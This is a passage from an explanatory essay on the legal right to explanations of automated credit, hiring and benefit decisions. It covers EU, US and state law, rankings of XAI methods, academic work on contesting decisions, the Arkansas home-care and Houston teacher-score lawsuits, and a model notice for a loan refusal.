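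Even so, probably few people can use Article 86 yet. It covers decisions based on a "high-risk AI system listed in Annex III". Article 6 makes the systems on this list high-risk, but it is among the postponed provisions. A decision-maker can argue that no system is legally high-risk until Article 6 applies. A rejected job applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list, and that an employer doesn't need a technical standard to explain a rejection.

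The decision-maker has a better argument in Article 111(2), which the same law amended. Under that article, the AI Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already in use before the new date, 2 December 2027, only if the systems later undergo "significant changes in their designs". Operators include the organisations that use a system as well as those that build it. On a plain reading, a private employer or lender does not have to give an explanation under Article 86 before that date, and afterwards has to give one only for systems that are new or significantly changed. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

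Article 86 would then be in force but apply to almost nobody, which a court might see as a reason to read Article 111(2) more narrowly. The exemption for older systems could also cause disputes for years. If the invented lender retrains its model on newer loans, the weights change but the four features stay the same, so the lender would probably argue that the design had not changed. But new weights alone can change which correction would reverse a refusal, as in the earlier retraining example.

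Until a court decides, a rejected borrower in the EU should rely on both the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive. A job applicant rejected by a person after an automated ranking has the weakest position, because the directive doesn't cover jobs and the GDPR's right to an explanation may not apply.

### Reasons for refusal in the United States

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which sets out the details, a US lender that refuses credit to a consumer must either give the specific principal reasons or tell the consumer that they can request them. The duty is the same whether a loan officer or a neural network made the decision.

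The lender can't just write that the applicant didn't meet its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. "Your score was below 0.80" would be insufficient, while "missed payments" could be enough. The official commentary adds that a lender has to state the real reason even if the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness. For example, if the age of the applicant's car lowered the score enough, the lender has to name it.

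This gives more people a reason than the EU ruling does, and applicants would not have to show that the decision was solely automated. But the reason is often less informative, because the lender doesn't have to state what change would have led to approval.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, issued two circulars on how these duties apply to complex models. In 2022, it stated that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if this prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that not understanding their own model is no defense. In 2023, it warned lenders against picking the nearest phrase from the sample form in Regulation B when the real reason isn't on it. For example, a lender that reduced a credit limit because of where a customer shopped would probably have to be more specific than "purchasing history".

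The bureau withdrew the circulars in May 2025. They had interpreted the law without creating new duties, so the statute and Regulation B still require specific reasons. A customer who sues a lender can still make the same argument, but no longer has the regulator's published view to support it. The withdrawal also removed a clear warning to lenders that post-hoc explanations must be accurate enough for a refusal letter.

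These rules cover credit, but for other decisions, such as hiring, people depend more on state law. California's privacy regulator has adopted rules for technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and loans. Businesses that use this technology must comply from January 2027. If a person asks, a business must explain in plain language the logic of the technology and how it used the output in its decision about them.

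California's rules have some of the GDPR's limits. They don't apply if a person who understands the output reviews it along with other information and has the authority to change the decision. The state's privacy law also exempts data covered by federal financial privacy law, so the rules don't cover much ordinary bank lending. Businesses may leave trade secrets out of the explanation, whereas in the EU a company has to submit the claimed secret to an authority or court, which weighs the competing interests.

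Colorado's SB 26-189 also takes effect in January 2027. Some of its practical requirements depend on the state's rulemaking, so companies operating nationwide can't yet rely on California's text as a common standard.

### Scoring methods against the AI Act

None of these laws prescribes a technical method. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) tried to identify which existing methods come closest to meeting the AI Act's requirements. They scored ten methods from 1 to 5 on properties such as stability, and a legal expert on the team decided which properties each article of the Act requires.

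For Article 86, the expert considered four properties mandatory. The explanation should include only features that influenced the result, include all of them, stay the same for similar cases and mention few features. Resistance to deliberate manipulation counted as a partial requirement, with half the weight. A full account of the model's reasoning wasn't required, since the article covers only the "main elements" of the decision.

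With each score divided by 5, the calculation is

robustness = (stability + 0.5 × resistance to manipulation) / 1.5

faithfulness = average of "no irrelevant features" and "no missing features"

overall = average of robustness, faithfulness and "few features"

SHAP, for example, scored 4 out of 5 for both stability and resistance to manipulation. Its robustness is (0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8) / 1.5 = 0.8. Applying the formula to the study's scores for five of the methods gives:

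| Method | Robustness | Faithfulness | Few features | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.33 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP (rules fitted with the help of SHAP values) | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| DiCE (a program that finds several counterfactuals) | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Sovrano and colleagues also varied the legal weights by up to 0.2, and the ranking of the best methods stayed the same. The scores are more doubtful than the weights, since the team derived the scores from reading the literature, with ChatGPT producing first estimates that the team then revised one by one.

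SHAP's lead depends on two generous scores. It received 4 out of 5 for stability, although Hwang and colleagues found that its results change between runs. It received full marks for leaving out no influential feature, although a feature with zero attribution can still matter a great deal. If these scores were 2 and 3, SHAP's overall result would fall to 0.64, behind the next three methods in the table.

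Sovrano and colleagues do not regard the scores as proof that a method complies with the law, and companies should not either. The ranking also differs from what the EU court suggested. The court mentioned describing changes in the data that would have led to a different result, as DiCE does. It was interpreting the GDPR, but the words "clear and meaningful" in Article 86 are similar enough to the GDPR's that a court might borrow the earlier reasoning. A lender that sends a list of SHAP values because SHAP ranks first could still fail to give an explanation that an ordinary applicant understands.

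### Explanation or justification

Górski thinks the search for the best technical method of explanation is a mistake. These methods were built for developers, and in earlier research by Górski and colleagues, even lawyers didn't know how to interpret their output. The lawyers were used to facts, evidence and chains of argument, but received texts in which a program had highlighted the most important words. A consumer who receives a list of weights is unlikely to understand it any better. Górski argues that if the law accepts such a list as an explanation, companies will comply formally without helping consumers.

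Górski's alternative rests on a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, which is how someone actually arrived at a conclusion, and the context of justification, which is the set of reasons that support it. Courts work with the context of justification. A judge has to set out the facts and the law and show how the decision follows from them, but doesn't have to account for the brain activity or mood behind it. A higher court can then check the argument.

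A lender would likewise have to state the facts of the case, the relevant law and contract terms, and an argument leading from them to the refusal, and could not simply refer to the score. Górski compares a bank that buys a score with a judge who hears an expert witness. The judge may nearly always follow the expert but can't just write that the expert has decided. European data protection guidelines similarly ask companies to explain why the categories of data they use are relevant. According to Górski, Berlin's data protection authority was the first to require a justification for automated decisions.

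Attributions can show the invented applicant that two years at the address lowered the score by 0.40 compared with the average applicant, but not why a lender should be allowed to count this against anyone. If the lender had to justify its decision, it would have to give a reason, which might be weak enough for the applicant to challenge.

A lender can write a convincing justification without knowing what caused the result. For example, the lender might write that the applicant's file shows a missed payment and heavy use of credit, that both are associated with default, and that responsible lending requires caution. Each step is reasonable, but the letter would read the same if the missed payment belonged to someone else or if the model had relied on the applicant's postcode. Górski suggests that language models could draft justifications, with a layer of logical rules to keep them accurate.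 The rules would help only if they checked the letter against what the credit model did, so the lender would still need a technical explanation.

The EU court's words "actually applied" also suggest that justifying a method isn't enough. Even if Dun & Bradstreet had written an excellent defence of rating customers by socio-demographic data, CK would not have known which profile the phone operator had received. Górski argues that courts don't insist on reconstructing individual results, citing a 2023 Amsterdam appeal judgment that required only the general weights, valid for all cases. The 2025 EU ruling, however, requires an explanation of how the company reached the specific result.

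Much of Górski's criticism concerns how explanations are presented. It is convincing against raw weights and highlighted text, but a technical method can also produce a statement that most borrowers can understand, such as "using 37% of your credit limit would have led to approval".

The comparison with judges also fits some decisions better than others. A court can test a judge's reasons against the law, and if they hold up, the judgment can stand whatever the judge was thinking. Welfare decisions are similar because the law sets out who is entitled to a benefit. An office that stops a payment has to show that a legal condition wasn't met, and a fraud score doesn't show that. But nobody has a legal right to a loan. A lender can set its own threshold, so apart from rules on discrimination and permitted data, there is little law to test its justification against. Credit scoring, Górski's example,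 is therefore one of the harder cases for the argument. The borrower's best chance is usually to show that the lender had a wrong fact or didn't follow its own rule, which requires knowing what the lender actually did.

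## What people need in order to contest a decision

To get a refusal reversed, an applicant has to give the lender a reason it should accept. Freiesleben and colleagues judge such reasons by the decision-maker's own standards. A refusal can be wrong because the applicant would in fact repay, or because the applicant's actual features meet the lender's own threshold. Applicants can seldom prove that they would have repaid a loan they never received. An error about their features is easier to show, and a lender that wants to follow its own policy should correct it.

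### Why a strange explanation doesn't prove a wrong decision

Many researchers expect explanations to expose errors by clashing with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues tried this with a decision tree trained on the German Credit data. The tree refused an applicant who had asked for a loan of 1,344 and would have approved the same person for 1,382. LIME also gave the size of the loan a positive weight. Larger loans are normally harder to repay, so the tree had probably gone wrong somewhere. (It was right in 68% of test cases, while approving everyone would have been right in about 70%.)

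The applicant still can't tell whether the tree should have approved the smaller loan or refused both. In a simplified example from the paper, each person's true probability of repaying equals a single feature x, and the threshold is 0.5. The model outputs 2x when x is below 0.5, and 2 − 2x otherwise.

| Applicant | True probability | Model's estimate | Decision | What looks wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
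| x = 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | Refused, correctly | Someone with x = 0.26 gets approved |
| x = 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 | Approved, correctly | A higher x lowers the estimate |

Both applicants have found a real fault in the model, but the lender made the right decision about each of them. In the upper row, the lender's mistake was approving the other person, whose true probability is only 0.26.

Freiesleben and colleagues prove that this limit is general. If similar people really should get the same decision, a counterfactual close to the applicant shows that the model decides wrongly about someone nearby. If a feature really should only help, a negative LIME weight for that feature is weaker evidence. It shows that at least one of the model's estimates nearby is inaccurate, provided LIME's formula fits the model closely, but every decision nearby may still be right. Most models are inaccurate somewhere,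 so this is a weak reason to reverse a refusal.

Common sense can also be wrong about which decisions are errors. The invented lender refuses an applicant who uses 38% of their credit limit and approves an otherwise identical one who uses 37%. Neither decision is an error, because any threshold separates some people who are almost the same.

Anchors, the rules under which a model nearly always gives the same result, can conflict with a belief that certain facts are enough to justify a decision. The paper's argument is less convincing here. Suppose that, by the lender's standards, everyone with no missed payments and an income above 60 deserves approval, but the model refuses one of them. The applicant can show that the refusal is wrong without an anchor. The paper's counterexample works only because its rule doesn't cover the person concerned. Loan applicants rarely know of such a rule, but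 benefit claimants may, because the law sets out who is entitled.

### Conflicting models, wrong inputs and missing facts

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that concern the decision itself. One is disagreement among equally good models. Suppose the invented lender trains 20 models by the same procedure, varying only choices it has no strong reason to make one way or the other. Twelve refuse the applicant and eight approve. If refusal is correct, eight models are wrong, and if approval is correct, twelve are. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about this applicant:

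chance of error ≥ min(share that approve, share that refuse) = min(0.4, 0.6) = 0.4

Freiesleben and colleagues want the lender to draw the models at random, without regard to the applicant's features, so that it can't choose models that happen to agree with its decision.

They count such disagreement as grounds for reversal, but the formula doesn't justify that. It gives the chance of error before the lender picks a model. By the time the applicant complains, the lender has picked one that refused the application. If refusal is correct, all twelve models that refuse are right, including the lender's. The split is a good reason to examine the application more closely, but it doesn't show that the lender should approve it.

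Wrong inputs are stronger evidence against a decision. If the applicant proves that the missed payment belongs to someone with the same name, and the lender's model approves the corrected application, the lender can defend the refusal only by doubting its own model. To argue this, the applicant needs to see the recorded values and find out what the model outputs for the correct ones. Freiesleben and colleagues propose "what-if" access, which would let people run the model on a limited number of inputs they choose.

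Several small errors can together change a decision even if none of them would alone. Suppose the missed payment is genuine, but the applicant's income is 45, not the recorded 40, and they have lived at their address for four years, not the recorded two. Correcting either value raises z from 1.0 to 1.2, and the lender still refuses. Correcting both raises it to 1.4 and the lender approves, so an applicant who tested one correction at a time would give up too early.

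The last kind of evidence is facts the model never considered. A student accused of cheating can produce handwritten notes or earlier drafts, which a professor will consider even though the detection software did not. The invented applicant might have held the same job for ten years. In the earlier example, 73% of all people with the applicant's score repaid, but 90% of those who had been in their jobs longer did. If the applicant belongs to that group, the refusal follows from the four recorded features but is wrong once the lender knows about the job.

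Freiesleben and colleagues support this with a theorem that more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions if the probabilities are right. The theorem holds for a threshold of 0.5 but not for every threshold. Suppose the lender approves 200 people with a repayment rate of 85% and is wrong about 30 of them. A new feature then splits them into 100 people with a rate of 95% and 100 with a rate of 75%. The lender now refuses the second group and is wrong about 80 people, 75 of whom would have repaid. Its profit still rises from €50,000 to €75,000, because it loses more money on a default than by refusing someone who would have repaid.

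Appeals don't have this problem, because the people who bring new facts have already been refused. If the lender approves 100 of them and 90 repay, it makes 10 mistakes, compared with 90 if it had refused them all. But the lender may have no data on how time in a job affects repayment. The applicant then has to argue that it matters enough, and the two sides negotiate.

### Objections to the rule itself

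Applicants can use all three kinds of evidence to hold the lender to its own goals, but not to challenge those goals. The evidence doesn't help an applicant who thinks that a short time at an address shouldn't count against anyone, or that a threshold of 0.80 excludes too many people who would repay. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave ethical objections to other research. They also assume that both sides want a correct decision, and they leave open who should supply the evidence or mediate when one side doesn't.

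In an August 2026 paper, Huang and Grote expect the two sides to have opposing interests and include discrimination among the grounds for a challenge. They discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whose case led to a lawsuit over personality tests in hiring. To contest a rejection, Behm would need to know that a better test result would have led to an interview. He would also have to show that his illness lowered the result and that it had little bearing on the job. If changing only an applicant's race would have led to an interview, that alone might be enough to contest the rejection.

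This is consistent with the proofs about nearby errors, which concern whether the model judged the applicant correctly. A rejection that depends on race can be unlawful even if the prediction is accurate.

Huang and Grote argue that people should be able to rely on any counterfactual about a forbidden trait, whether or not it is the nearest one. Checking them all is laborious because traits have to be tested in combination as well as singly. A model might reject a Black woman and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept a white man with the same record. With three traits and one alternative for each, there are 7 counterfactuals to test, and with ten there are 1,023. A decision-maker that chooses which counterfactuals to disclose can leave out the damaging ones.

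Contesting some decisions also requires expert knowledge. In another of their examples, a hospital's model predicts that a vegan patient is at high risk of chronic fatigue, presumably from a lack of iron. But the patient has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to cause too much iron, so the usual pattern doesn't apply. A counterfactual about diet would help only someone who knew how diet and thalassemia were connected.

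For errors in the data, Huang and Grote think it is simpler to show people their records than to hope they are given the right counterfactual. For other errors, they propose that people ask the model questions with help from a case worker, with a limit on the number of questions to protect the model and other people's data. A case worker who had seen mixed-up credit files would tell the invented applicant to ask about the missed payment first.

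The suggestion of case workers comes from the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh. As Huang and Grote recount, she bases the right to an explanation on "informed self-advocacy", people's interest in knowing enough about the rules applied to them to plan their lives and defend themselves. Critics reply that this demands more openness than businesses, governments or even scientists usually provide, and that most people couldn't interpret the information. Some would rather have independent institutions certify that models are safe.

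Certification and self-advocacy catch different errors. An institution can find out that a model is unreliable for young applicants, but it won't notice that one person's file contains a missed payment by someone with the same name. The applicant may be the only one who can spot the mistake. Explanations therefore matter for the accuracy of decisions, even if one rejects Vredenburgh's argument about self-advocacy.

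### What legal experts made of four explanations

Researchers seldom test explanation methods with the people meant to use them. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) cites one survey in which only 20% of methods had been tested in a user study, and another in which 21% of counterfactual methods had.

For their own study, they contacted about 30 legal experts on the GDPR and automated decisions, received nine valid questionnaires, and held six interviews of about half an hour. The experts played the part of a bank's legal adviser and judged explanations of two loan refusals. The model had rated both customers as high-risk, correctly in one case and wrongly in the other. Each expert saw a SHAP chart for the whole model and two of three decision-level explanations.

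| Explanation | Experts who saw it | Useful for contesting the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, whole model | 9 | No |
| SHAP, one decision | 8 | Evenly divided |
| DiCE (several counterfactuals) | 6 | Yes, by a small majority |
| LORE (one rule for the refusal and one for approval) | 4 | No, or undecided |

The experts generally found the explanations hard to understand and incomplete. The model-level chart contained nothing about the customer, and one expert couldn't see how to build an argument from it. Several wanted plain text instead of charts. The experts appreciated that DiCE gave information about the individual features behind the decision, and one thought this would let people check that the bank had entered their data correctly. But they mostly considered DiCE inadequate for checking that the decision was lawful and fair.

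Nine participants are too few to rank the methods, and they were lawyers judging what a bank's customers would understand. But if lawyers struggle with a SHAP chart, the average borrower is unlikely to do better. The lawyers also gave much the same answers about the mistaken refusal as about the correct one.

One expert thought the counterfactuals would "make a customer happy" by showing how to become more creditworthy, but found that they didn't help in assessing discrimination. Perceived fairness is therefore a poor measure of whether people can contest a decision. If an explanation persuades a customer that a mistaken refusal was fair, the customer is less likely to appeal.

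### The Arkansas home-care formula

Two American court cases show what people did when the decision-maker gave them too little information to contest a decision. The first concerns home carers in Arkansas, who help disabled and elderly people with tasks such as bathing and dressing. The state pays them through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Nurses used to decide how many hours of care each person needed. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services, the state began allocating hours in January 2016 with a method called Resource Utilization Groups.

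The news report *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (2018) describes an algorithm that sorted people into categories based on about 60 descriptions, symptoms and ailments. Each category came with a number of hours of care. The algorithm filled about 20 printed pages and was difficult to decipher without an expert.

Bradley Ledgerwood and Ethel Jacobs sued in federal court in May 2016. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016), a statement from the plaintiffs' lawyers, gives Jacobs's age as 90. According to the docket, Justia's *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie*, the judge dismissed Ledgerwood's claims in July for lack of standing. He ordered the state not to reduce Jacobs's care before the final decision but declined to stop it from using its assessment tool.

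After a three-day trial in October, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas gave Jacobs a partial victory in *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016). She won her claims that the state had given inadequate notice but lost her claims about "ascertainable standards", meaning standards that people can find out and apply. The court dismissed her claims about hearings but left her free to bring them again. The following July, it awarded $83,787.30 in legal fees, payable on behalf of Jacobs's estate. Most of the award was for 378.9 hours of lawyers' work.

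In January 2017, seven people, including Ledgerwood, sued in state court. They argued that the department hadn't properly described the new method when it adopted the rule. They also alleged that the change had cut their hours by 43% on average, according to Justia's summary of the first appeal, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. The judge temporarily barred the state from reducing their care, and that November the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld the order. It also held that the plaintiffs didn't have to complete the department's own appeals before going to court.

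On May 14, 2018, Judge Wendell Griffen ruled that the department's public notice did not mention the specific nature and significance of the change. He barred the state from using the method for anyone until it adopted a proper rule. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018) reports that the department obtained approval for an emergency rule later that week. The court held the department in contempt, but the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette later reported that the state's Supreme Court had overturned that order.

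The department eventually adopted a new rule, and the circuit court lifted its ban. In April 2019 the Supreme Court of Arkansas dismissed the state's appeal in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* because there was nothing left to decide. By then a successor system was in use. *Elder v. Putnam*, a later federal case, describes how a contractor's nurse asks questions and an algorithm uses the answers to determine eligibility.

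These rulings were based on how the state had announced its method, not on whether it had calculated anyone's hours correctly. Seven people could therefore stop the formula for everyone without proving a single miscalculation. But their win was limited, because the state could use another algorithm once it had followed the right procedure. The framework of Freiesleben and colleagues does not cover such a challenge, because the plaintiffs objected to how the state had made the rule.

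### The Houston teacher scores

In the second case, the school district in Houston, Texas, began in 2011 to rate teachers partly by a "value-added" score, which compared the growth in their students' test results with the statewide average. The software company SAS calculated the score with a system called EVAAS. The *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas describes how SAS divided each score by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, and sorted the results into five ratings.

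If the standard error is 2, a teacher who scores 4.02 points below average gets −2.01 and the lowest rating, "well below". A teacher who scores 3.98 points below average gets −1.99 and the next rating up. The teachers' expert testified that there was no meaningful difference between −2.01 and −1.99.

A teacher could lose their job because of the rating. For several years, student performance made up half of a teacher's appraisal, and the district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. Between 20% and 25% of those teachers left in each of three school years.

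Under Texas law, a teacher facing dismissal could bring a representative, question witnesses and present evidence to a hearing examiner, but none of this let them check the score. SAS kept its code and methods secret even from the district, which didn't verify or audit the results. Teachers received a general description of the system and a list of the students linked to them. The district conceded that teachers couldn't reproduce their scores from this information. Even the teachers' expert, who had much more access to the code, failed to reproduce them.

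Proving an error might not have helped either. The district told teachers that it couldn't recalculate one person's score without paying to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which might change everyone else's results. Judge Stephen Smith concluded that a teacher would need the data behind all the scores to verify one of them. By contrast, the loan applicant in the invented example can check a score with the formula and four recorded values.

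Smith relied on an earlier case in which two air traffic controllers were dismissed for drug use after a laboratory had destroyed their urine samples. An appeals court had found their hearings unfair because the controllers couldn't have the samples independently tested. Smith held that the teachers were likewise entitled to test their scores, and let their claim about unfair procedure go forward. He wrote that the right remedy was to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". A public employer that can't disclose how it calculates a score may therefore have to stop using that score to dismiss people.

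The teachers lost their other claims. The Constitution requires only that a policy be a rational way to pursue a legitimate goal, and even a "blunt" tool can meet that standard. One of the teachers' own experts agreed that the scores were correlated with teachers' effect on test results.

The district stopped using the scores in 2016, and the parties settled in 2017. According to AFT, a national teachers' union, the district agreed to restrict its use of value-added measures and to pay $237,000 towards legal costs. The lawsuit was one of more than a dozen that teachers' unions filed around the country at about the same time, according to Education Week (2017).

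### What makes human review worth having

Houston argued that the score was only one factor a hearing officer might consider. Smith replied that it "beggars belief" that an officer would freely disregard the measure the district itself used to identify ineffective teachers. The district also evaluated principals on whether it met its goal of removing those teachers, so the people who knew a teacher's work best had a reason to accept a low score.

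The teachers alleged that supervisors had to align their ratings of classroom teaching with the scores. The district denied having such a policy, and Smith found enough evidence on both sides to leave the question open. If the allegation was true, the classroom rating was no longer an independent check.

People don't always defer to a score. In the American admissions study described earlier, a higher score had no statistically detectable effect on officers who also read essays and other material. But a reviewer who has only the score has little basis for disagreeing with it.

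In the invented refusal, an employee who sees 0.73 and a threshold of 0.80 can confirm in seconds that the lender followed its rule. To discover the namesake, the employee needs access to the credit bureau's file and enough time to read it and compare dates of birth. To reverse the refusal, the employee also needs the authority to do so.

The share of appeals that succeed is a poor measure of review quality on its own. Suppose 50 of 1,000 refused applicants appeal and the lender reverses 20 refusals. That is 40% of appeals but only 2% of refusals, and nobody knows how many of the 950 unappealed refusals were also mistaken. A high rate may mean that reviewers are independent, or that the original decisions were careless. In the Federal Trade Commission's study of credit reports, most people who found a potential error got a report changed, but researchers had prepared their disputes, so people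 acting alone may do worse.

The timing of a review matters too. A judge ordered that Jacobs keep her hours during the lawsuit. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by people who sued Arkansas over the later system, reports that the system found 30% of those on the programme ineligible for any care. Many lost their care immediately, before they could appeal. Winning months later doesn't make up for the missed care if someone needs help getting out of bed.

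### What a usable notice contains

In October 2026, Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student at the University of North Texas, filed a comment on Colorado's draft rules for its law on automated decisions. *Making review rights usable*, published by Contestability, summarises the comment. Thornhill's example is a job applicant who learns only that the employer considered "employment information", which doesn't tell the applicant what to investigate. An applicant who learns from the notice that the employer had four months of relevant experience on file and required twelve can question the record, how the employer counted the months, or the conclusion it drew from them.

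Thornhill also wants notices to separate the factors behind a system's output from the organisation's reasons for acting on it. Other proposals include a reviewer who can change the outcome, protection from avoidable harm during the review, and a record of what the human decision-maker considered. Colorado has not adopted these proposals.

Together with the evidence Freiesleben and colleagues describe, they suggest the following notice for the invented refusal. Its contact details, deadlines and results from other models are also invented.

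| Item | Entry | What the applicant can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and who made it | Refused on 3 March. The model's score was 0.73 and approval requires 0.80. No employee changed the result. | See how close the result was and whether a person was involved |
| Every value used, with its source | Income 40 and two years at address, from your application. 50% of credit limit used and one missed payment, from the credit bureau's file of 3 March. | Find false or outdated entries and learn where to correct them |
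| Details of each negative entry | The missed payment concerns a card account. The lender's name and the payment date are attached. | Recognise an account that belongs to someone else |
| Corrections that would reverse the decision | No missed payment, an income of 50, 37% of the limit used, or six years at the address. Smaller corrections may be enough in combination. | Decide which entries to check first, and test combinations with an online tool |
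| Results from equally good models | 8 of 20 would have approved the application. | Ask for a closer look |
| Facts not considered | The model doesn't use time in your current job or savings. You may send evidence of either. | Add information that could change the assessment |
| Review | Write to the named reviewer within 60 days. The reviewer can approve the loan and will reply in writing within 14 days. | Send the objection to someone who can act on it |

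The first three rows matter most for the applicant with the namesake, because they show that the missed payment was on a card the applicant never had. The lender already holds most of this information if it kept the records described earlier. Providing the results from other models would take more work, because the lender would have to train and store those models.

The full table is too long for a first page, so the lender could begin with the decision, the recorded values and the reviewer's address, and put the rest on later pages. Advice on how to qualify next time belongs under a separate heading, so that an applicant with a false entry on file doesn't pay down a card instead of disputing the record.
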